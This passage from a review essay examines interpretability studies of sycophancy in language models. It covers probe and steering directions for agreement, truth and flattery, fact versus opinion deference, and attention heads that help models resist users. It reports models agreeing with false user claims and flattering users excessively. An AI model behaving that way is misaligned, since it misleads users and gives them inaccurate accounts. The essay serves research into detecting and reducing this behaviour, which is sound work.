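The published curve is thus what we would expect if the early layers represented only the reply's agreement with the user's claim, and a truth signal then grew until it was about as strong as this agreement signal. The partial realignment from layer 35 onward would then mean that the truth signal had weakened relative to the agreement signal.

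Selective steering follows from the same assumption. Adding A − T pushes the model toward agreement and away from truth. Both pushes favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, so sycophantic agreement rises, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement changes little. Subtracting A + T pushes the model away from both agreement and truth, which reduces genuine agreement and has little effect on sycophantic agreement. This account also fits the SycophancyEval results and the finding that steering still worked after the researchers removed the other subspaces. When A and T are equally long, A − T and A + T are at right angles, so removing one leaves the other intact.

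A truth signal is likely here because eight of the nine datasets, and the choice to read activations at the end of a statement, come from research on truth. Since the truth and the model's own answer coincide on the filtered questions, T could track whether a statement is true, whether it matches the answer the model would have given or, with scripted replies, whether it is unsurprising. The negated datasets make it less likely that T tracks only familiar word pairs, such as a city and its country, but they don't distinguish between the other possibilities.

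Vennemeyer and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that sycophancy is a learned policy rather than just a tendency to echo the user. They leave open how it relates to honesty and deception. The evidence for two directions is consistent with a learned policy but doesn't prove there is one.

Their four cases would allow a sharper test. If agreement and truth simply add up, then changing a reply from true to false should shift the activations in the same way whether or not the reply agrees with the user:

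(sycophantic agreement − genuine agreement) − (incorrect disagreement − correct disagreement) = 0

Each term is the average activation for that case. A remainder clearly larger than the one from shuffled labels would show that the model represents false agreement separately from "agrees" and "false". If there were no remainder, the sycophantic-agreement direction would only be a combination of those two more general directions.

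Some evidence suggests that truth does not explain everything. Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy direction with "truthful" directions from earlier work and found limited overlap. They concluded that factual accuracy and resistance to deference depend on related but distinct mechanisms. But their direction came from attention heads and from models reacting to a user's doubt, so it may not be the one that Vennemeyer and colleagues found at the end of scripted replies. Limited overlap is also consistent with a direction that combines agreement and truth, since A − T is only partly aligned with T.

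Despite this objection, subtracting A − T would still reduce false agreement while leaving true agreement largely intact, which subtracting A alone would not do. But it would work partly by strengthening the truth signal, so its success could not show that sycophancy can be removed without changing the model's representation of truth.

### Praise has no correct answer to check against

The truth objection does not apply to praise, because Vennemeyer and colleagues added flattery to true and false replies alike. However, their data include genuine agreement to compare with sycophantic agreement, but no genuine praise to compare with flattery. They note that praise has no objective ground truth, and they treat all the flattery in their data as sycophantic. Their direction therefore separates replies with flattery from replies without it, and a model could use the same direction for a deserved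 compliment.

Their measure of praise is also very unlike ordinary conversation. They had the steered model complete "you are" with a single adjective, and a classifier scored the result as negative, neutral or positive. The 38.75-point effect in Llama-3.1-8B therefore shows that steering makes the model produce more flattering adjectives. They did not test whether it would also make the model flatter users more in a full answer.

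The same group took up the question of when praise is excessive in a later paper. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, compare the praise in a reply with the amount that the situation warrants:

excess praise = the larger of 0 and (observed praise − warranted praise)

Users deserve more praise when their contribution is better than one would expect from them. A five-year-old who solves an easy sum deserves more praise than an engineer who does the same. The researchers labelled the praise in 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as appropriate or excessive, and fitted the weights in their measure to some of these labels. On the rest, the measure reached an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.851 for the amount of praise alone. It reached 0.843 against the labels of two experienced schoolteachers, who agreed only moderately with the researchers and with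 each other. It is therefore possible to set a standard for excessive praise, but the standard depends partly on whose judgement it follows.

By this measure, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies contained excessive praise, as did 15.1% of GPT-5.4's, 29.0% of Qwen3-30B's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. The rates depended heavily on the subject, and Claude's was 41.9% on moral reasoning but 0.3% on chemistry. The models also adjusted their praise only slightly to what the user had done. Warranted praise in GPT-5.4's conversations rose from 0.04 in the tenth of cases that warranted the least to 8.12 in the tenth that warranted the most, while observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

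These findings suggest that the flattery inserted in the earlier study was unrepresentative. It appeared in replies about sums and simple facts, where current models rarely overpraise anyone, and it often complimented the user or the question. Most praise in *Sycophantic Praise* was about the user's answer, for example calling an ordinary argument unusually nuanced. Praising an answer this way comes close to endorsing it, whereas a model can call the user brilliant and still tell them they are wrong. Praise and agreement may therefore overlap more in real conversations than in the earlier study's scripted replies.

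The later paper measures only behaviour, so it cannot show whether they do. But it includes users of different ability, which suggests a test. Researchers could keep the compliment and the answer fixed, vary whether the user is a child or a professor, and compare the activations. A direction that separated the two cases might represent only the user's age or profession, so it would also have to work for other kinds of user. If it did, it would be a better candidate for sycophantic praise than a direction that detects compliments.

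## Deference on facts, deference on opinions, and different motives for agreeing

Opinions, like praise, can't be checked against a correct answer, so since 2023 researchers who steer models have distinguished opinion sycophancy from factual sycophancy, which some call "dishonest sycophancy". Early evidence pointed to a common cause. In Llama-2-7B, steering with a direction computed from opinion questions also changed how often the model repeated popular misconceptions.

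The distinction between deferring on facts and deferring on opinions matters because a model can override a correct answer only when the question has one. If the same process produces both kinds of deference, it must involve more than overriding a truth signal. If different processes produce them, an intervention that protects correct answers may not make the model less likely to adopt the user's opinions.

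Opinion sycophancy is also harder to define. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered open agreement with a user's checkable errors and 30 covered open agreement with a user's opinions. They point out that early definitions compared the reply with a correct answer and so don't apply to opinions. One substitute is Buchan's test, in which the user takes each side of a topic in turn. The test showed that Llama-3-8B had a stable preference for books over movies. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better, which alone would look sycophantic, but it usually rejected the reverse. Even agreement with both sides can be a misleading sign of sycophancy. The model usually agreed with either view about the ethics of zoos, yet steering reduced this agreement by only 24%, compared with the 72% predicted from its behaviour on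 other topics.

### The same pushback on facts and opinions

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, judge sycophancy by whether the model changes its position. In their factual conversations, the user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In their opinion conversations, the user states a strong view and the assistant disagrees or takes a more neutral position. The user then pushes back with one of ten phrases, such as "That's not correct", and the model replies. The reply counts as sycophantic if the model accepts the user's false claim or endorses the user's opinion as its own.

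GPT-5-mini wrote the opening exchange for 3,000 conversations of each kind, and Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the final replies. GPT-5 labelled each reply as sycophantic, not sycophantic or neither. For each model and each kind of conversation, the researchers kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples with similar average lengths. A human annotator checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 88% of them.

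Because GPT-5-mini wrote the corrections, some of the factual cases may reflect gaps in Gemma's or Llama's knowledge rather than sycophancy. The pushback phrases also contain no answer, although the user's claim appears earlier in the conversation. Chen and colleagues found that bare doubt and a stated opinion act partly through different attention heads, so the results may not apply to other kinds of pressure.

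To decide whether the two kinds of sycophancy are separate, Baez and colleagues borrowed the idea of double dissociation from the study of brain damage. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to one brain area impairs speaking and damage to another impairs understanding speech. If researchers had seen only patients who could understand but not speak, speaking might just be the harder task. Also finding patients who can speak but not understand makes that explanation much less likely.

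### One direction in Gemma, two in Llama

Baez and colleagues tested in a language model whether a probe or steering vector made from one kind of conversation also worked on the other. They trained the probes on the residual stream at the end of the final reply. The table shows each probe's AUROC.

| Model | Tested on | Trained on facts | Trained on opinions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
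| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked almost as well on the other, while in Llama it lost much of its accuracy. A probe trained on both kinds worked well in Llama too, but this doesn't require a shared representation, because the sum of two directions nearly at right angles can still work well on both kinds.

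Steering gave similar results. The difference-in-means directions for facts and opinions had a cosine similarity of +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest sycophancy rates produced by steering with each direction.

| Model | Direction from | Change on facts | Change on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 68 | 82 |
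| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 64 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 22 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 11 | 59 |

Baez and colleagues set out a strict standard, under which changing one behaviour should leave the other intact. Llama doesn't meet it, because the factual direction changed deference on opinions almost as much as deference on facts. The results do meet a weaker standard, since the opinion direction had the larger effect on opinions and the factual direction had the larger effect on facts. This crossover counts against a single underlying process. If both behaviours rose and fell with one process, the direction that affected it more would have the larger effect on both, as a proof in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* shows.

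The crossover depends on the difference between 22 and 11 points, and the 11-point effect varied erratically with steering strength. Even a clear crossover would not show that Llama has two separate circuits. According to *Systemic neuropsychology*, earlier work has found double dissociations in distributed networks with no separable components.

The cosines also bear on whether these directions combine agreement with truth. Let A and T again be the vectors for agreement and truth. Giving way on a fact adds A and loses T, so the factual direction is A − T. An opinion is neither true nor false, so the opinion direction is just A. If A and T are at right angles,

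cosine = |A| ÷ √(|A|² + |T|²)

Gemma's cosine of 0.84 fits this account if T is about 0.65 times as long as A. But the formula can't give a negative number, so it can't explain Llama's −0.11. Llama may represent agreement about facts and agreement about opinions differently, or the two directions may reflect some other difference between the replies.

### The wording of the replies

The models' phrasing may explain why the probes transfer between facts and opinions in Gemma but not in Llama. When Gemma gave in on a fact, where the Nile flows, it wrote, "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and apologised. When it gave in on an opinion about museums, it began, "You're right to push back." The activations come from the end of the reply, so a probe could learn to detect such phrases. If Gemma uses similar phrases for facts and opinions while Llama uses different ones, the probes would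 show this pattern even if each model had a single mechanism for both kinds of deference.

To test how much can be detected from wording, Baez and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies alone. In Gemma, it scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, within 0.02 of the activation probes. In Llama, it scored 0.88 and 0.84, compared with 0.91 and 0.92 for the probes. The activations therefore add little in Gemma and somewhat more in Llama. These scores come from training and testing on the same kind of conversation. Training the word classifier on facts and testing it on opinions would show whether wording alone reproduces the difference between the models.

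The steering results are harder to explain this way, because the directions changed how often the models gave in to the user. Still, a direction that makes a model begin with an apology could easily make it end by agreeing.

A shared direction also doesn't mean that a model defers equally often on facts and opinions. Among clear replies, Gemma deferred in 74% of the factual conversations and 26% of the opinion ones, while Llama deferred in 34% of the factual conversations and 44% of the opinion ones. Gemma may represent both kinds of deference alike, while something earlier in the network makes it much more likely to defer on facts.

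### Treating facts and opinions separately

If Llama has separate directions for deference on facts and deference on opinions, steering along each with its own strength should work better than using one direction for both. Baez and colleagues computed a single direction from a mix of factual and opinion conversations and compared it with the two separate ones. They allowed at most 10% of the replies to be unclear.

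| Steering in Llama-3.1-8B | Lowest factual sycophancy | Lowest opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| One combined direction | 11% | 14% |
| Two separate directions | 9% | 7% |

The gain on opinions is substantial, but some improvement was likely anyway. The combined direction is roughly an average of the other two, so a search over two strengths covers settings close to those available with one strength, plus many more. Each test set had only about 100 conversations, though the results are averages over five runs. The lowest rates for facts and opinions may also come from different settings, in which case no single setting achieves both.

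Shapira and colleagues found stronger evidence that the two kinds of sycophancy can be separated. They pruned, or set to zero, weights selected only for factual sycophancy. This lowered the rate at which users could get the model to change a correct answer from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Adoption of a user's framing of a subjective situation stayed at 91% in Llama and rose from 95% to 98% in Qwen. Reversals of a moral judgement under pressure fell only slightly, from 33% to 28% in Llama and from 54% to 52% in Qwen.

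The framing scores started near their maximum, so a modest weakening of the tendency might not have shown. Larger drops were possible, since a system prompt telling Llama to put truthfulness above approval lowered its score from 91% to 50%. The experiment shows only a single dissociation, because the researchers didn't prune weights chosen from opinion examples and then test the models on facts. But it doesn't need a probe, so it avoids the problem of wording, and it agrees with Baez and colleagues' result for Llama.

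### Three proposed motives

A person may agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid a conflict. Jain and colleagues looked for counterparts of these three motives in Gemma-2-9B. They built a persona for each motive using HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits. The approval-seeking persona, for example, combines flexibility and liveliness with low sincerity.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 948 situations that put someone under social pressure. In one, a doctor praises Sarah, a patient with unspoken doubts about her treatment. A system prompt gave Gemma a persona, and Gemma replied as Sarah. All three agreeable personas thanked the doctor and kept quiet about the doubts, while a neutral persona raised her questions. Gemma was therefore playing a character who defers to someone else, rather than deferring to its own user.

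Jain and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the reply. Most of each activation reflected the situation, so they subtracted the neutral persona's activation for the same situation:

δ = h(persona, situation) − h(neutral, situation)

Linear probes identified the persona with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onward, and clustering without labels recovered the groups perfectly at layer 18. The replies were much harder to tell apart. GPT-4o-mini identified the persona behind a reply 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five personas. It recognised 92.2% of the replies from the fifth persona, which was told not to be sycophantic. It mistook about half of the conflict-avoidant replies for warm ones and recognised only 18.7% of them.

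The gap between 100% and 57.8% exaggerates how much is hidden inside the model, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-4o-mini judged the replies without such training. A classifier trained on the replies might have done considerably better.

### Why perfect separation is weak evidence

Each persona had one fixed system prompt, and the last token's activation can carry information from every word of it. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting which prompt the model had read. Activations from prompts that asked Gemma to play a sailor, a baker and a nurse would probably separate just as well, but that wouldn't suggest that the model uses three different mechanisms. Subtracting the neutral activation removes the effect of the situation but not the effect of the persona prompt's wording.

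The prompts also don't isolate the motives. The warm persona's prompt tells the model to prioritise "keeping people happy and avoiding conflict above all else", so it overlaps with the conflict-avoidant persona. This may be why the two were close together in the activations and easy to confuse in the replies. A better design would use many differently worded prompts for each motive, train the probe on some and test it on the rest.

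Jain and colleagues addressed the problem with 80 new scenarios that had no persona prompt. To elicit warmth, twenty featured a vulnerable person seeking reassurance. Another twenty included an offer of recognition or promotion, twenty included a threat of anger or retaliation, and twenty were neutral. A new probe distinguished the three supposed motives with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22, compared with 33.3% by guessing.

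This rules out the persona prompts as the only source of separation, but each motive now always appears with the same kind of scenario, so the probe may be distinguishing a crying friend from an angry manager rather than one motive from another. The probe also uses activations from before the reply, so it would classify a scenario as conflict-avoidant even if the model then objected.

Applying the original probe to the new scenarios is a better test, because the persona wording can no longer help the probe. Its accuracy was 35% at layer 18 and 45% at layer 22, not far above guessing. Jain and colleagues attributed this to a constant shift caused by the persona prompts, and standardised the two sets of activations separately to remove it. Accuracy rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22, the best of the six layers.

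The transfer between the two settings may come from a general representation of threat rather than a motive for agreeing. The conflict-avoidant prompt mentions backlash and disapproval, and the matching scenarios contain threats, so both could activate that representation. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could keep the threat fixed and compare replies that give in with replies that don't.

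### What the supposed motives share

Much of Jain and colleagues' evidence suggests a common process. The largest components of the three shifts (for warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance) were almost parallel and accounted for about 40% of the shifts' variance. The cosine between average shifts was 0.87 for warmth and conflict avoidance, 0.75 for warmth and approval-seeking, and 0.63 for approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. Jain and colleagues think the common direction is the one that ordinary sycophancy vectors capture.

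Subtracting the same neutral activation from every persona inflates this overlap, however. Suppose two personas and the neutral prompt shift the activations by vectors a, b and n, which have the same length L and are all at right angles. Then

cosine = (a − n) · (b − n) ÷ (|a − n| |b − n|) = L² ÷ 2L² = 0.5

Two unrelated personas would thus have a cosine of 0.5. The measured values are higher, so the personas probably have something in common, but part of the "common sycophancy direction" may only reflect their shared difference from the neutral prompt. A simple check is possible with the persona told not to be sycophantic, which should shift the activations in the opposite direction if this is really a direction for sycophancy.

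The three personas also largely shared attention heads. Of the 96 heads Jain and colleagues tested, 26 mattered at least 1.5 times as much for warmth as for the other two, and none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Their abstract refers to "distinct attention circuitry", but these results don't support that for all three personas.

They then removed up to 32 directions for each persona from the last token and compared the effect on the predicted next word with two reference points:

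necessity = (effect of removing the directions − effect of removing random ones) ÷ (effect of zeroing the whole layer − effect of removing random ones)

By this measure, the directions never accounted for more than 7% of the layer's effect. Adding eight directions to a neutral run, however, recovered 98% of the shift for approval-seeking. The averages were 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance, but both varied so much between situations that they are not very informative.

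The low necessity scores suggest that the directions are not bottlenecks. They are weaker evidence that the motives share a mechanism, because the persona prompt remained in the context. If a layer loses the information, later attention heads can read it from the prompt again. The prompt therefore makes the motives easy to separate but also makes removing the directions ineffective.

### Evidence about motives without personas

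Researchers usually can't observe intent directly, as Ye and colleagues note, but they can vary the reason a user gives the model to agree. Shapira and colleagues included prompts in which the user only wished for an answer, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by the wrong option. A wish is not evidence, so a model updating only on information should largely ignore it. Yet Llama-3.1-8B gave way to such prompts 57.7% of the time, about as often as it did to the beliefs and doubts used to select the weights. Qwen2.5-7B gave way 73.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for beliefs and doubts.

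This fits poorly with the idea that sycophancy is only excessive updating, though some of the prompts are close to instructions, which models learn to follow. Pruning the weights selected using beliefs and doubts also lowered deference to wishes, to 38.7% in Llama and 36.0% in Qwen. So on factual questions, agreement for these different reasons seems to depend partly on the same weights.

The most effective kind of pressure also depends on the model. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged correct answers to trivia questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer 49.7% of the time when asked "Are you sure?" and 37.7% of the time when told that the answer was upsetting. Llama-3.2-1B switched more often when told that the answer was upsetting (52.4%) than when asked "Are you sure?" (37.8%). A set of motives found in one model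 may therefore not apply to another.

Different measurements can suggest different motives for the same model. In Gemma-2-9B, the neutral persona's activations were closest to conflict avoidance in 84.7% of situations, but its replies were closest to approval-seeking in 54.2%. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), a preliminary study of small Llama and Qwen models, found that the sycophancy direction aligned most with extraversion and hardly at all with emotionality or conscientiousness. Jain and colleagues' warm and conflict-avoidant personas rely heavily on those last two traits.

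### Three meanings of "distinct"

Jain and colleagues count modes as distinct if a classifier can tell them apart. By that standard, factual and opinion sycophancy are distinct in every model tested. Baez and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish sycophantic replies about facts from those about opinions, and it scored 1.00 in both Gemma and Llama. Yet in Gemma, a direction derived from either kind of sycophancy steered both kinds. A classifier's success at separating two cases may show only that they concern different subjects.

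Baez and colleagues mainly test whether a direction for giving way transfers, which is a more demanding standard. Shapira and colleagues use pruning to test whether removing what supports one behaviour leaves the other in place. Vennemeyer and colleagues apply a similar standard when they steer agreement and praise separately. These tests can give different results because two behaviours may have different directions in the residual stream and still depend on the same attention heads.

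The results also depend on when researchers read the activations. Baez and colleagues read them after the reply, when the model had already given way or stood firm. Aamir and Bin Adil read them just before the reply. Their direction for giving way seemed to work on the examples used to compute it, but on new questions its AUROC was only 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. The same method had an AUROC of 1.00 for detecting whether the user had pushed back at all. Their models were very small, though, and Buchan could predict agreement on new topics before the reply with an AUROC of 0.81 in Llama-3-8B. But his topics included settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth, which may have made agreement easier to predict.

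The difference between Gemma and Llama in Baez and colleagues' study may be real, since the procedure was the same for both, but comparing two models can't show whether it comes from their size, their training or the way they phrase a concession. Pruning could help test whether Gemma-3-12B uses one mechanism for both kinds of deference. If it does, removing the weights behind its factual sycophancy should also make it less ready to adopt opinions. Pruning did not have that effect in Llama or Qwen.

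## Whether sycophancy uses the model's representation of truth

A model that agrees with a user who says Sydney is the capital of Australia has given a false reply. Many models have an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones. If sycophantic agreement involves that signal, a probe trained on ordinary falsehoods should detect the agreement, and reducing sycophancy might disturb the signal.

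In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes for ordinary falsehood barely detect sycophantic agreement. Pandey (2026) found that the attention heads that respond most to a user's false claim are largely the ones that respond most to any false statement. These results are compatible, though they seem to disagree, because they concern different moments in the exchange and different comparisons.

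### Truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave models simple true and false statements and found that sufficiently large models represent the difference linearly. They also introduced mass-mean probing, which uses a difference-in-means direction as a classifier, and showed through interventions that such directions affect a model's output.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) used a one-layer transformer to show one way a model trained to predict text could learn a truth direction. In the training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so a model that can tell whether the text so far is accurate can predict the rest better. The small model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false.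 If large models learn the distinction for the same reason, it should apply to a user's claim too, since that is part of the text so far.

A truth direction found in one setting may not work in another. Early probes often failed on negated statements, and later work explained some of these failures by using two dimensions instead of one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding an instruction to judge correctness can change the direction. For some simple factual tasks, the directions with and without the instruction were almost at right angles, and probes trained without it often did much worse on prompts that included it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that directions for factuality can also shift during a conversation. A probe trained on isolated statements may therefore fail after a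 user has stated an opinion, even if the model still represents truth in some other way.

### Five kinds of truth, and sycophancy

Ying and colleagues tested how far a truth probe transfers. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. The model processed each statement, except the ethical ones, as its own reply to "Please tell me a fact."

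For sycophancy, they used multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and related subjects. They first recorded the model's answer to each question without a user opinion, then asked again with a short biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who named an answer. In the sycophantic examples, the model dropped its own answer for the expert's. In the honest examples, the expert named the answer the model had already chosen, and the model kept it. Each sycophantic example was paired with an honest one that used the same question and biography.

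The main tests used Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. For example, the probe for definitional truth reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. But these probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic agreement, barely above chance. A sycophancy probe also transferred poorly to truth, reaching 0.60 on definitional statements. It scored above 0.95 on sycophancy, so sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies were clearly separable in the activations.

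This design gives the result particular weight. In the data of Vennemeyer and colleagues, a direction for false agreement could simply combine "agrees with the user" and "is false". Here, both members of a pair agree with the user, so agreement cancels:

(agreement + truth) − (agreement) = truth

If the model represented only those two properties, an ordinary truth probe should have separated the pairs. It did not, which suggests that the model represents sycophantic replies in some additional way, or represents their falsity differently.

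Less interesting explanations are possible. The long biography and list of options make these prompts very unlike "Please tell me a fact", and truth directions are sensitive to such changes. The model may also be unsure about many of the sycophantic answers. It answered sycophantically on only 8.5% of questions, and did so more often when its original answer was wrong or its confidence was low. On such questions, the truth signal could be weak whether or not a user is present. Ying and colleagues found similar results when they kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, and separately when they kept only those where it gave its original answer a probability above 0.5. But even when an answer is correct and above that threshold, the model may be much less sure of it than of the number of sides of a triangle.

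Researchers could help decide between these explanations with a control that keeps the biography and options but has the user name no answer. They would then make the model reply with either its own answer or a wrong one. If an ordinary truth probe also failed on those replies, the prompt format or the model's uncertainty would explain the failure. If the probe succeeded on them, its original failure would have more to do with sycophancy.

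Ying and colleagues also tested a case in which a true statement counted as a lie. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so telling the truth broke the instruction. A probe trained on these examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, apparently because it had learned something related to literal truth with the labels reversed. A probe trained on sycophancy did not show this reversal, so it seems to detect something largely unrelated to ordinary truth.

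### When two directions count as similar

The ordinary cosine between two probes poorly predicted whether one would work on the other's data. It was close to zero for most pairs, including the probes for definitional and empirical truth, which transferred almost perfectly. The activations of Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation in these data lies along fewer than 100 directions, so two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still give nearly the same scores.

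Ying and colleagues therefore used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it:

weighted cosine = w₁ᵀΣw₂ ÷ √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together.

Suppose that there are only three dimensions, which vary independently, and that the two probes are (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3). The ordinary cosine is

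(1 − 9) ÷ 10 = −0.8

so the probes appear to be nearly opposite. Now suppose the variances of the three dimensions are 100, 1 and 0.01. The weighted cosine is

(100 × 1 − 0.01 × 9) ÷ (100 × 1 + 0.01 × 9) = 99.91 ÷ 100.09 ≈ 0.998

The probes differ only in the third dimension, which varies so little that it hardly affects any score. They would therefore rank almost all real examples the same way.

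Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues say that the geometry explains the transfer, but this is partly true by definition, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies those data almost perfectly, another will do well to the extent that its scores correlate with the first one's. The weighted cosine therefore confirms that truth and sycophancy probes give unrelated scores, but it doesn't explain why.

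A small ordinary cosine between two fitted probes is weak evidence that a model represents two things separately, which is a reason for caution about other results in this literature. Testing each probe on the other's data is more informative.

### A probe for everything, and its effect on answers

Single-domain probes failed on sycophancy, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, about as well as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that some truth directions work for all kinds of truth, some for a few and some for only one. Poor transfer therefore shows that a probe trained on narrow data missed the general direction, which can still exist.

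However, "general" here means only that a single probe can detect both kinds of falsehood. If ordinary falsehood lies along x and sycophantic falsehood along y, at right angles to x, a probe along x + y can detect both even if nothing in the model uses that combination. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility as a reason why the general direction might be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

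Their steering experiment fits that explanation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions while steering it along each direction at layer 15. For each question, they measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth widened the gap by 0.05 on average, which raises the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. Steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07, and steering along the direction specific to sycophancy narrowed it even more.

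If the sycophancy direction were an ordinary truth direction, the same steering should have improved discrimination, so the result is further evidence that the two directions differ. It also shows that their effects are not fully independent, since a direction found from deference changed how the model ranked plain facts. But the effects were small, and the questions contained no user opinion, so the experiment does not show how the sycophancy direction affects sycophancy.

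Shapira and colleagues studied a related question using the model's weights. The weights they selected for sycophancy overlapped far less with those selected for factual retrieval than with those selected for following reliable sources. This suggests that deferring to a user and recalling a fact rely on different weights. But part of the difference comes from the method. Before selecting any weights, the researchers excluded those that mattered most for answering neutral factual questions, which would by itself reduce the overlap with factual retrieval.

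### The same heads for a user's error and any other falsehood

Pandey looked for shared components instead of shared directions. The sycophancy prompts read "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?", with either a wrong or a right answer filled in. The factual prompts, which used different questions, asked whether a statement was true or false. For each attention head, Pandey averaged what it added to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and measured how much this changed between wrong and right answers:

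importance = length of (average output for wrong answers − average output for right answers)

Pandey then ranked the heads separately for the two tasks and counted how many appeared near the top of both lists. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two top-15 lists shared 13 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the shared fraction ranged from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%.

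Some of this overlap has little to do with truth. Tasks about sentiment or topic also shared four to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, probably because some heads are active in many kinds of judgement. The overlap was usually larger for tasks that involve correctness, at 12 to 25 times chance. When Pandey changed the comparison task in Gemma-2-2B so that it no longer required judging correctness, the overlap fell from 13 heads to 5.

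A head's output can change a lot without affecting the answer, so Pandey ranked heads again by activation patching in three smaller models. The two tasks shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is still above chance, but it is a much smaller overlap than the 21 of 32 heads shared in the same model when ranked by change in output. The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore weakest in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that most of the other studies use.

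Path patching tests the connections between components. It replaces a head's output along one route, for example from that head to another, and leaves the other routes unchanged. The effect on the answer measures how much that connection matters.

In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey measured the effects of 275 connections in both tasks and found a correlation of 0.993. In Phi-4, where the comparison also included a task in which the prompt told the model to lie, the correlations ranged from 0.988 to 0.995. A correlation this high can depend heavily on a few very strong connections, and all the tasks require some kind of verdict. Even so, the shared heads seem to work together in much the same way whether they process a user's mistake or an isolated falsehood.

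### These heads help the model resist the user

When Pandey set the shared heads' outputs to zero in Gemma-2-2B, agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false task barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore reduce sycophancy in Gemma rather than cause it.

Removing the whole "sycophancy direction" also raised sycophantic agreement, from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B. This makes sense because Pandey computed the direction by comparing cases where the user was wrong with cases where the user was right. "The user is wrong" would be a more accurate name for it, and a model that loses this information is less likely to disagree.

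The next table shows whether the pattern holds in other models. It gives the change in the logit of agreement minus the logit of disagreement after Pandey silenced either the shared heads or other heads with equally large outputs. A positive number means a shift toward agreement.

| Model | Shared heads silenced | Comparison heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |
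| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |

In five of the six models, the shared heads reduced agreement with the user, although in Mistral their effect was only slightly larger than that of the comparison heads. In Qwen3-8B, they increased it. That model agreed with every wrong opinion before the intervention, and silencing the heads lowered its agreement by 61 percentage points. The claim that these heads help a model resist the user therefore doesn't hold for every model.

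Qwen3-8B's accuracy doesn't show whether silencing the heads preserved its knowledge. The model scored 50% on the true-or-false task both before and after, which is chance because half the statements were true, so it had no accuracy above chance to lose. The figures for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B, which went from 68.5% to 67.5%, are more informative but still modest. If Gemma knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, a score of 69% would mean that it knew only about 38% of them, and some of its agreement with wrong opinions would probably come from ignorance rather than sycophancy.

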